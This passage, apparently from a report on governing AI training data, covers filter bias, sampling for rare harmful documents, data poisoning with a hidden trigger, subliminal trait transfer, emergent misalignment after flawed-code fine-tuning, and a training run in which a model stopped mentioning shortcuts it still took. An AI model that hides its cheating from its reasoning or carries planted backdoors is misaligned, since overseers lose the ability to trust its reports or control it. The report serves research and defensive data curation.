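A curator's judgements about text become the model's defaults, including what it treats as normal English or as too rude to repeat. They can also affect what the model learns about its own performance. For example, a company might filter out messages containing swear words from the data its coding assistant learns from, to stop the assistant from becoming abusive. Programmers probably swear more when the code is broken than when it works, so the filter would remove complaints more often than thanks. The assistant would get less feedback on its failures, and the remaining messages would make its users seem happier than they were.

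Nobody would find this by reading the accepted data, which would contain only polite and mostly contented messages. Lockwood had the same difficulty with records that archivists had destroyed. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of the word list only because they could rebuild the dataset without it, and they recommend that anyone who filters web text document what they exclude. A company that trains a model on private conversations has no public copy to return to, so it could make the same measurement only if it had kept the rejected messages.

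A purely random sample of rejected pages would include too few by minorities to show how the filter treats them. The counts that Deas and colleagues give for the two versions of C4 suggest that the list removed about 30 million pages, and that the classifier would label around 166,000 of these as African American English. A random 1,400 of the rejected pages would therefore include about eight with that label, perhaps half of them mislabelled. Cook's remedy of sampling small groups separately works here too, provided that people who speak the dialect read the extra sample. The curator also needs a matching sample of accepted text, because a group may have many rejections only because it writes a lot.

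Sorting text by group has its own risk. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking writers' demographics on a large scale would amount to invasive surveillance. A company with a live product could often avoid this by comparing rejection rates between countries, product languages or customer organisations, which it already knows, instead of guessing each user's race from their spelling.

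## Can reviewers see what is harmful in the data?

Reading a sample is a good way to find a problem that affects a noticeable share of the data, such as a filter that removes a dialect. It works less well when only a few records are harmful or when careful readers disagree about which ones are. Some data also causes harm through properties that a person can't see by reading it.

### How many documents would someone have to read?

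Suppose a share *p* of the documents in a training set is harmful. A reviewer who picks one at random gets a harmless one with probability 1 − *p*. If she picks *n* of them independently, the chance that every one is harmless is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is small, this chance falls to 5 per cent once she has read about 3/*p* documents. The table applies this to someone who reads one document a minute and works 2,000 hours a year.

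| Harmful documents | Sample with a 95% chance of including one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 years |
| 250 in a billion | 12 million | 100 years |

If 250 documents in a billion were harmful, a sample of 18,000, about as many files as the archivists examined at the FBI, would have a 0.45 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

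The number 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. It tested data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change what a model learns. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase and to behave normally otherwise. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

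The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but 250 planted documents were enough for every size, and 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when the team poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests.

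The figure may not hold for today's leading models, which have far more than 13 billion weights, or for attacks subtler than producing gibberish, which is fairly harmless. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. That is mildly encouraging for a model that keeps learning, though every update also gives an attacker a new chance.

If a reviewer reads 18,000 random documents and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 6,000 are harmful. A set of a billion documents could still contain up to about 166,000 harmful ones, more than 600 times as many as were needed in the experiment.

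Archivists can work with much smaller samples than reviewers of training data because they usually want to know what a series is like in general. Bradsher and Ambacher (1992), in *Archival Sampling*, report that the FBI appraisal set a minimum of 35 files for any class of more than 1,500 cases. If a tenth of the files in a class were valuable, a sample of 35 would miss all of them 2.5 per cent of the time. Overlooking one valuable file in a million also does less harm than overlooking a few hundred bad documents in training data, because the archivist loses only that file, while the documents can affect everyone who uses the model.

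Reviewers are more likely to find harmful documents if they know where the data came from. If all 250 documents came from one website that supplied 100,000 pages, a reviewer who sampled that site separately would need to read only about 1,200 of its pages for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. This is a good reason to sample every source and every new group of users separately. An attacker who knows about this can spread the documents over many sources, but that takes more work.

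Software can also narrow the search, because it can check all one billion documents. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000. It will flag about a million documents, of which 248 are harmful. A reviewer who reads 12,000 of the flagged documents will probably find at least one harmful one, with 99.9 per cent less reading than she would need without the filter. But somebody must already know what this kind of harm looks like to build the filter.

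### When careful readers disagree

The calculation so far assumes that a reviewer recognises a harmful document when she sees it. If she recognises only half of the harmful documents, she has to read twice as many documents, or 24 million in the hardest case. Lawyers have measured how reliable this kind of reading is, because in large lawsuits and investigations they pay people to read huge numbers of documents and mark the relevant ones.

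In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two professional teams separately re-review 5,000 documents from a review that a telephone company had carried out for the US Justice Department. One team marked 24.2 per cent as relevant and the other 28.8 per cent. They agreed on 70.3 per cent of the documents, but two teams marking documents at random at those rates would have agreed on 61 per cent. Both teams marked only 28.1 per cent of the documents that at least one of them marked.

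When reviewers disagree this much, whoever decides how to combine their verdicts has a lot of influence. If the teams had been removing harmful training data, requiring both to object would have removed about 12 per cent of the documents, while requiring only one objection would have removed 41 per cent. The teams were judging relevance to a lawsuit, which is a different question from harm to a model but hardly a vaguer one.

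People who rate chatbot answers agree somewhat more. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), selecting them partly by how well their judgements matched the researchers' own. The contractors who produced the training data agreed on which answer was better 72.6 per cent of the time, and a second group agreed 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

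If every comparison has a right answer and the raters make mistakes independently, 72.6 per cent agreement means each rater is right about 84 per cent of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 93 per cent of the time. Bradsher and Ambacher similarly advise archives to use several reviewers on a large sample, so that one person's "prejudices and arcane interests" don't skew the result.

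Adding reviewers helps less when they all miss the same thing, which may well happen if they have similar backgrounds. It also can't settle disagreements about values. If one reviewer likes a blunt answer and another finds it rude, neither has made a mistake, and a vote only shows which preference is more common among the reviewers. A curator could distinguish missed harms from disagreements about values by mixing in some documents that everyone accepts are harmful. Reviewers who miss those need better instructions or more time, while disagreement about the rest may mean the company's policy is unclear.

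### A preference hidden in numbers

Some training data can pass on a trait without containing any sign of it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't only numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists.

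*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which a student model, when asked for its favourite animal, chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher model with a general tendency to misbehave also passed on that tendency, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations from the data.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the work with other models and preferences. They compared each student with a control that had learned from an ordinary teacher's numbers. In one case, the control named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06 per cent of answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78 per cent.

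They also trained a simple classifier to tell lists written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. A person reading the lists would presumably do no better.

The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes, and used another model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on the accepted paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a control. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, and no person checked that the paraphrases were faithful.

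Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, propose that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, through accidental connections in its weights. In their explanation, the student has the same connections because it starts with the same weights, so learning to imitate the numbers moves it towards the preference. To test this, they added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. If the transfer had relied on meaning, such as the association of cats with nine lives, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another.

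Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They found no transfer when they trained all the weights. They also found that the effect often depended on context. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them.

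Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named cats 3 per cent of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87 per cent of the time when they trained only the smallest LoRA adapter. But with 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. The same data can therefore be harmless under one training method and harmful under another, so a curator can't fully judge a dataset without knowing how the company will train on it.

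Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B, one of their three models, and for a few animals, training that should have increased a model's preference reduced it. Most experiments involve simple preferences, and the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model.

A company that trains its assistant on the assistant's own work logs meets that last condition. The danger is greatest during a repair. Suppose the company restores a checkpoint from before a fault and retrains it to imitate later logs, after removing every log that shows the fault. The faulty checkpoints also wrote the remaining logs, so training on them might bring the fault back. The experiments did not test this, but the precaution is easy. If each log's label includes the checkpoint that wrote it, staff can leave out every log from the faulty checkpoints without reading any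 of them. Gisler and colleagues also suggest tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data.

Checking where data came from can also fail, because selection alone can transmit a trait. Feng and colleagues reproduced a method that generates no new text. A model with a preference for owls chooses which pairs to keep from an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers. A student model trained on the chosen pairs can acquire the preference for owls, even though every record is genuine and unaltered. To check for this, a reviewer would have to examine how the pairs were selected, including any model used to select them.

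### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In other cases a reviewer can see that the data is bad but not how it will affect the model. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 answers to programming requests. The answers contained security flaws without warning the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

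The rate depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the best-known figure, 20 per cent, came from eight questions the original team had chosen because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, giving the models 240 unfinished sentences to complete. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's good behaviour, so they compared each model trained on flawed code with a copy trained on secure code. One unfinished sentence was about a betrayal of trust. The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the one trained on flawed code described hunting the person down with a gun.

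The effect appeared again in GPT-4o but was consistent in only two of the 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three more showed it in one of two training runs. The AI model that scored the answers agreed only moderately with a second AI judge, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It gave the same score 94 per cent of the time when it rescored answers, but that doesn't show that the scores are right.

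Rates in other studies vary even more. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that after narrow training on medical, financial and sports material, models gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of unrelated questions, respectively. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models that found a rate well under 1 per cent. The effect is real, but nobody can yet predict from a narrow dataset whether a particular model will show it.

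A programmer reviewing the flawed code might well reject it. But she would probably see it as a quality problem and accept some of it in an otherwise useful data stream, not expecting it to affect how the model talks about violence. The models in these experiments were trained only on flawed code, so the results don't show what a small share of it would do in a large, ordinary batch.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models learned most of the programming task before their general behaviour got worse, so stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping 93 per cent of the task performance on average. For one model, stopping at step 8 of 40 was enough. But a product that keeps learning has no natural place to stop, and several short rounds on similar data, each safe alone, might together cause the same harm as one long round. The company would need to test general behaviour after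 every update, including updates that taught only programming.

### Shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a work log includes this reasoning, a reviewer might find a cheat there that isn't obvious in the result. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) gives a reason for caution. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well as the work.

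The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so Google could study it as an unplanned experiment. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the scorer couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change.

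A reviewer who searched these logs for admissions of shortcuts would have thought the model was becoming more honest. If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. In that case, the number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

Curators could produce the same effect without any penalty. Suppose a company trains its assistant to imitate past work logs but rejects every log whose reasoning admits a shortcut. The assistant still learns from logs in which the model cheated without mentioning it, because those pass the filter. This resembles Cursor's mistake with broken tool calls. Checking the work itself, for instance by looking for deleted tests, and using the reasoning only as a lead for investigators would be safer.

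### Filtering again and again

One proposed remedy is to have the model repeatedly help clean its own training data. In Young's *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, a model trained on the full collection scores every document against a written set of rules, and the developer removes those that score badly. The developer then trains a new model on the remaining documents and has it score them again. Because documents are removed and never added, the process must eventually stop at a point where the model accepts every document it was trained on.

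If each round removes a fraction *f* of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after *n* rounds is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The gain can be large even if later rounds remove a smaller fraction. In Young's example, the first round removes 80 per cent and the second removes half the remainder, which leaves 10 per cent. He argues that this makes oversight easier, because people can check the final collection by reading a random sample, which they can't do with a model's weights.

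The formula assumes that the filter has some chance of catching every harmful document. Suppose instead that it can't recognise a fraction *b* of them at all. The share left after *n* rounds is then

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)^*n*,

which never falls below *b*. The table shows the result for a filter that removes 80 per cent of the harmful documents it can recognise in each round.

| Rounds | Harmful documents left, no blind spot | Harmful documents left, 10% blind spot |
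|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

With the blind spot, almost all the benefit comes from the first three rounds. The number lists from a teacher model that prefers owls are entirely in the blind spot of a filter that judges meaning, so no number of rounds would lead it to remove one for the right reason.

Young acknowledges that a new model might share its predecessor's blind spots or have worse ones, since a model that has seen little harmful text may be bad at recognising it. Kenneth Li and colleagues found some evidence for this worry: models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity more distinctly. Young thinks obvious abuse would still stand out as unusual, but he points out that some documents are harmless individually and dangerous together, and that repeated filtering may leave these in the data. He ran no experiments,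 so it isn't known how many rounds of filtering would be worthwhile.

The final check also gets harder as the filter gets better. If filtering removes 99 per cent of the harmful documents, reviewers need a sample about 100 times as large to have the same chance of finding one that remains. A clean sample would still put an upper limit on the share of documents that reviewers would recognise as harmful, which is useful for common kinds of abuse.

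### Judging data by what it does

Data attribution estimates how much each piece of training data changed a particular behaviour, regardless of what the data looks like. The most direct method is to compare models trained with and without the data. With a test for flattery, OpenAI could have compared versions of GPT-4o trained with and without the user ratings it had added, and learned whether the ratings caused the flattery.

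Retraining without part of the data is practical for whole streams but not for single records. A company with four data streams needs four extra training runs to leave out each in turn. Trying every combination takes 15 runs in all, and would also show whether two streams that are harmless separately do damage together. If one run takes two hours, 15 would take 30 hours in sequence, or two hours with 15 times as much hardware. Nobody could retrain once for each of a million records.

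For single records, researchers estimate the effect from each example's gradient. They find the change in the weights that would make the tested behaviour more likely, then calculate how far each training example pushes the same way. For one small step of training,

change in behaviour ≈ step size × (example's gradient · behaviour's gradient).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has only two weights and the behaviour's gradient is (1, 0). An example with gradient (0.3, 0.4) scores 0.3 and encourages the behaviour, while one with gradient (−0.2, 0.9) scores −0.2 and discourages it, even though its gradient is larger.

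Calculating an example's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it, so scoring a batch roughly doubles the computation for a single pass. Storage is a bigger problem, because one example's full gradient has an entry for every model weight and takes up about as much space as a checkpoint. Researchers therefore compress the gradients or use them for only some of the weights, which loses some accuracy.

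Scores like these can detect some of what readers miss. Hadley and Gultepe gave some of their teachers a preference by adding a fixed push to the model's internal activity instead of an instruction. The average gradient of the resulting number lists pointed detectably towards that push, although the numbers would mean nothing to a person. The researchers report this result only for teachers biased in this way. They also warn that someone who correctly traces a behaviour to such data may still find that the connection makes no sense. A curator would then have to remove records that look harmless because of a measurement alone.

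Attribution also needs an observed behaviour to trace, so it can't help when a model misbehaves only in response to a phrase that nobody has tried. When a test does reveal the behaviour, attribution scores can make human reading much more productive. If the 250 planted documents were among the 10,000 with the highest scores, one person could read all 10,000 in about a month. A random sample that took the same person a century to read might contain only one planted document.

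Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for a hidden trait without knowing what it is. They fine-tune separate copies of the same model, each on a dataset that one teacher model wrote for a different task, and compare how the weights change. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should change by about the same amount each time, while a skill such as programming should change a lot with some datasets and little with others.

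The method favours directions in which the average change is large compared with the variance across datasets. Suppose three datasets move a skill by 9, 1 and 5 units, and a trait by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. The skill's average is five times as large, but dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.5 for the skill and 150 for the trait. In tests on seven tasks, the method recovered the teachers' favourite animals without any labels. Removing the identified direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

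A company could try this method on its own assistant, which writes code, summaries and conversations. Doing so would take one fine-tuning run per dataset. But the method always finds some direction, whether or not there is a trait, and it will miss a trait that appears in only some of the datasets or that the tasks themselves require. To find out what a direction represents, Egan and colleagues exaggerate the change until the model mentions its favourite animal in answers about something else. A person then has to read those answers and decide whether the trait is harmful.

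## Who should decide, and can the decision be given to a machine?

Tests can show what a dataset does to a model, but someone must still decide whether to admit the data and, later, whether to remove it. The people closest to a data stream know the most about it, but they usually also have the most to gain from using it. The FBI was in that position when it described its own files to the National Archives.

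### Five candidates

The table compares the people and systems that could make these decisions.

| Who decides | What they know | Their incentive | How others could contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | What each event in the logs means and how the scoring works | To improve the product quickly | Complain to the team's managers, if anyone outside the team finds out |
| Separate internal office | Anything in the company's systems, if it has direct access | To prevent costly failures, while keeping the goodwill of the managers who fund it | The product team can appeal to senior managers, but users usually can't |
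| Outside body | What the company submits, and what it finds by inspection | To avoid blame for harm | Public comment, formal appeal or a lawsuit |
| Users | What they meant, and often whether an answer worked | Privacy and a product that suits them, though a few may want to manipulate it | Each can withdraw her own data but not anyone else's |
| The model | The content of every record, but little about the people behind it | Unclear, because nobody can reliably read its goals from its weights | People can check a sample of its decisions, if it can't alter the log |

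The product team should have a say in the decision. Cursor's staff found and fixed both of the tricks that Composer had learned, and an outsider would probably have taken longer to understand what a broken tool call meant. But a team that has promised an improvement is likely to interpret an ambiguous result favorably. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, it gave good user ratings more weight than its testers' unease.

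Users' consent should weigh heavily in deciding whether a company may use their conversations, but it gives them much less control over what the model becomes. If someone withdraws her ratings because she dislikes flattery, the model still learns from users who enjoy it. A vote among users wouldn't necessarily help either, since those who tried the flattering model seemed to like it.

An outside body has a different bias. It may get the blame for approving harmful data but little credit when a model improves, so it has a reason to reject too much data. If it depends on the company for all its information, it may instead approve whatever the company shows it.

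### Proposing and approving

Accountants handle such conflicts of interest through separation of duties, so nobody can both propose and approve the same transaction. US records law works similarly. An agency proposes a retention schedule, the National Archives publishes a notice and invites comments, and the Archivist approves or refuses the schedule. The Archivist may also inspect most of the records.

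Outsiders can challenge the decision in court. In 2021 a federal judge set aside the National Archives' approval of a schedule for destroying records about immigration detainees, partly because the agency had not properly addressed comments about the records' research value.

Britain leaves more to the departments that create the records. They select what to preserve under policies they publish. Kuppili Venkata, Young and colleagues remark in *Alexa, is this a historical record?* that Jenkinson would still recognise much of the practice. The departments know their own work, but this arrangement is weaker when a department has something to hide.

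An AI company could adapt the American arrangement. Suppose the team behind a coding assistant wants to train on ratings from a new group of customers. The team would submit a proposal describing how the customers produce the ratings, how the company will score them and what share of the training mixture they will make up. A separate office would then draw its own sample from the raw logs and compare trial models trained with and without the ratings. It could approve the ratings, refuse them or limit their share.

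Until the office decides, the new ratings stay out of training and the old records stay in storage. Delay is fairly safe in both cases, except when the law requires the company to erase personal data, because waiting may itself be a violation.

The federal process can take months, which is too slow for a model that updates every five hours. The office would therefore approve standing rules and regularly check how the team had applied them. Either the team or the office should be able to stop updates on its own, but restarting them should require both.

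An internal office can keep up with the product and read private logs without sending them outside the company, but the chief executive can overrule it or cut its budget. An outside body is harder to overrule, so it could approve the dates for deleting evidence and check a sample of the internal office's decisions. It would need legal power to see the raw data, and it would need to hire staff who understand the product, which is expensive.

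### What the law requires when a system changes

The EU's AI Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Article 10, on data governance, requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to document where its training data came from and how staff prepared it, and to look for gaps and likely biases. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

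Article 15 of the Act covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. A hiring tool might create one if it learned from the careers of the people it had recommended, since it would have no data on how the rejected applicants would have done.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must have it assessed against these requirements, and it must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A customer can also become responsible. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists substantial modification among the acts that trigger Article 25, which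 gives the provider's duties to a company that makes such a change to somebody else's high-risk system.

Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. But for most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the same company can write the plan for future learning and approve it.

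Authorities can check afterwards, because they have a right of access to the training data. Providers must also monitor their systems after release, partly to deal with risks from systems that continue to "learn", according to a passage of the Act's preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu. So the EU has the inspection part of the records-law arrangement, but it does not require prior approval for most of these systems.

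These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026.

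Most coding assistants and chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties, such as publishing a summary of the content they used for training. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. None of these companies needs anyone's permission to add a data stream.

A manufacturer generally needs new permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

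The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for managing the data, retraining and testing the model, and releasing the update. The protocol includes the results the new version must achieve. Finally, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks. A plan can cover updates that staff approve one at a time or that software makes automatically. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title in 2025 and still recommends these three parts.

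Suppose a company sells software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining every three months on images from new hospitals if the software still finds at least 90 per cent of cases in every age group. If a new version finds 89 per cent in patients over 80, the company can't release it under the plan. The FDA advises that test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images, because a model may learn the quirks of one hospital's equipment.

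A manufacturer that departs from its plan is generally breaking the law, and the FDA can ask a court to seize the device or stop its sale. The agency also recommends that manufacturers tell users that the device has such a plan and, after an update, what data they used and how well the new version performs. A hospital could use this information to challenge an update. Other countries may adopt these plans too, since an international forum of regulators has finalised principles for doing so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

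### Where a plan approved in advance falls short

A change control plan closely resembles a retention schedule. In both, an organisation describes a class of future actions, an outside authority approves the description, and staff or software can then act many times without asking again. The FDA's version adds a safeguard by requiring each update to pass a test before release, whereas a retention schedule doesn't require staff to show that destroying a record did no harm.

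These plans depend on knowing what the system is for. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) describes the permitted changes as specific, limited, verifiable and within the device's intended use. People use a general-purpose assistant for thousands of things, and nobody can write an acceptance test for each. A developer could write in a plan that the assistant will learn from thumbs-up ratings, but couldn't list in advance everything it will learn from them. The GPT-4o update might have satisfied such a plan, since OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery.

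The FDA has only begun to consider how to regulate generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, invites comments but sets no policy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists some of the difficulties: these tools accept open-ended requests, may answer similar requests differently, and can change when their underlying model changes.

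That model often belongs to another company. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that manufacturers may have to monitor it as well as their own. The paper also raises the idea of a "competency assessment" based loosely on how doctors train, which might suit a general assistant better than a list of planned changes. This is untested so far because, according to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

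Reusing the same test questions for frequent updates also makes the tests less reliable, as Chan warned. A model that updates every five hours goes through about 1,750 versions a year, so the company would need a supply of new questions that the product team can't see.

One FDA rule could help with slow drift. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by comparing it with an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Suppose a coding assistant is allowed to lose up to 0.1 percentage points on a safety test at each update, compared with the previous checkpoint. After 50 updates, or about ten days, it could have lost five points without failing a check. If the company compared each checkpoint with the last one that outsiders had approved, it would notice the loss.

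Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that regulators could accept their certified limits on a model's weights as evidence of safety, which would avoid repeating some tests. But their calculation relies on a finite sample of cases, so the guarantee has some probability of failing, and regulators would have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Archivists try letting software choose

Rules still have to be applied to individual records, and archivists have tested how much of that work software can do. An informal estimate put the UK government's holdings at 16 billion emails and 3 billion documents, with about 9 billion more documents each year. Kuppili Venkata and colleagues describe how the UK National Archives gave files from its records system to five commercial suppliers and also built a simple tool of its own. The suppliers' tools had to judge each document by its content, without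 the folder names, which would have made the task too easy.

The archive tested its own tool on 18,767 documents, of which 4,296 belonged to categories marked for permanent preservation. It tried naive Bayes, logistic regression and random forest, three standard methods of judging documents by their content. Naive Bayes treats each word as a separate clue, while logistic regression can account for words that tend to occur together. The table omits random forest, which did slightly worse than logistic regression. The last row, added for comparison, shows what a rule that rejected every document would have scored.

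| Method | Correct decisions | Records worth keeping that it found | "Keep" decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 84% | 30% | 98% |
| Logistic regression | 96% | 90% | 93% |
| Reject everything | 77% | 0% | None made |

Naive Bayes was 84 per cent accurate overall, but it would have discarded about 3,000 of the 4,296 records worth keeping. Logistic regression would have discarded about 430. A company that judges a data filter by its overall accuracy could similarly overlook how many harmful records the filter misses, because harmful records are usually much rarer than the records worth keeping were here.

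The in-house tool with logistic regression did better than all five commercial products, but it had the advantage of using 96 per cent of the labelled data. One supplier used only 6 per cent because people had to label the examples by hand through its software. An archive with a disorganised shared drive would also have to label examples by hand.

Each document's label was the retention period that staff had assigned to its folder, so the scores measure agreement with past filing decisions. Nobody had measured how well people would label the same documents.

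Software that copies past decisions also copies their faults. In 1953 a British government committee advised against keeping records merely for their genealogical or biographical value, but such records later proved very popular with family historians. A tool trained on decisions from that period would continue to reject them. One product could give more weight to recent decisions, but this helps only if the recent ones are better. Rare categories are also a problem, since one that should have been preserved had so few examples that a tool might have missed it completely.

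Other trials had similar results. In *Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning as Practical Toolsets for Archival Processing*, Hutchinson reports that the state archives of New South Wales reached up to 84 per cent accuracy. In Illinois, archivists labelled 5,300 emails by hand, and the software then found 95 per cent of the emails worth keeping, with 80 per cent accuracy overall. Finding emails with restricted information took 20,800 labelled examples because such emails were rare. In another study, people who saw a classifier's predictions reviewed documents faster and more accurately.

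All these tools are much simpler than current language models, which would probably score higher. But a better model won't settle what counts as a correct answer. In *Archives and AI* (2021), Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues conclude that archivists will have to learn "to assess the assessments of machines".

Kuppili Venkata and colleagues, the archivists, set conditions for using such tools. They wanted records managers to keep the final decision, institutions to publish how they chose the training examples, and software to explain its decision on a particular record. None of the six products gave such an explanation.

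If a tool's confidence scores are reliable, people can make the final decision without reading everything, by concentrating on the doubtful cases. Suppose it sorts 100,000 files, with 99 per cent confidence for 80,000 of them and 75 per cent for the rest. It should make about 800 mistakes in the first group and 5,000 in the second, so a person who reads only the second group can correct 86 per cent of the mistakes. But if the tool is right only 95 per cent of the time when its confidence is 99 per cent, the unread files contain about 4,000 mistakes, so someone also has to check a random sample of them.

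Bayeck, Colavizza and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on Using Artificial Intelligence in Archival Appraisal and Selection*, drew on a webinar with 81 participants from several countries. They concluded that no single framework could suit every institution, and that human intervention "remains and will remain critical". They advised archivists to ask first whether they need AI, then to try it on a small set of records. They distinguished appraisal, which includes deciding what has value, from selection, which puts that decision into practice. They thought AI might have more potential in selection.

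### An AI model as curator

AI developers already delegate more than most archivists would. To build FineWeb-Edu, developers had a language model score several hundred thousand web pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on those scores to rate the rest of the collection. In 2026, Tice and colleagues used machine-written documents to teach models how a well-behaved AI acts. People wrote the instructions in both cases, but models did most of the judging and writing. Young's proposal for repeated filtering would go further by having each new model judge the training data for the next.

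There is a good case for giving the decision to a machine. A language model can read every record within a five-hour cycle, which people can't, and can give a written reason for each decision. Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard, since the two legal teams agreed so little on which documents were relevant. An AI curator might well make fewer mistakes than a tired person with a long queue.

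Its mistakes would be harder to catch, however, if the same model or a close relative also checked the work. Suppose two reviewers each miss a share *m* of the harmful records, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of bad examples and their misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of bad examples get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises to 5.5 per cent, and if the reviewers are identical, it is the full 10 per cent. Copies of one model probably share more blind spots than two people with similar training do.

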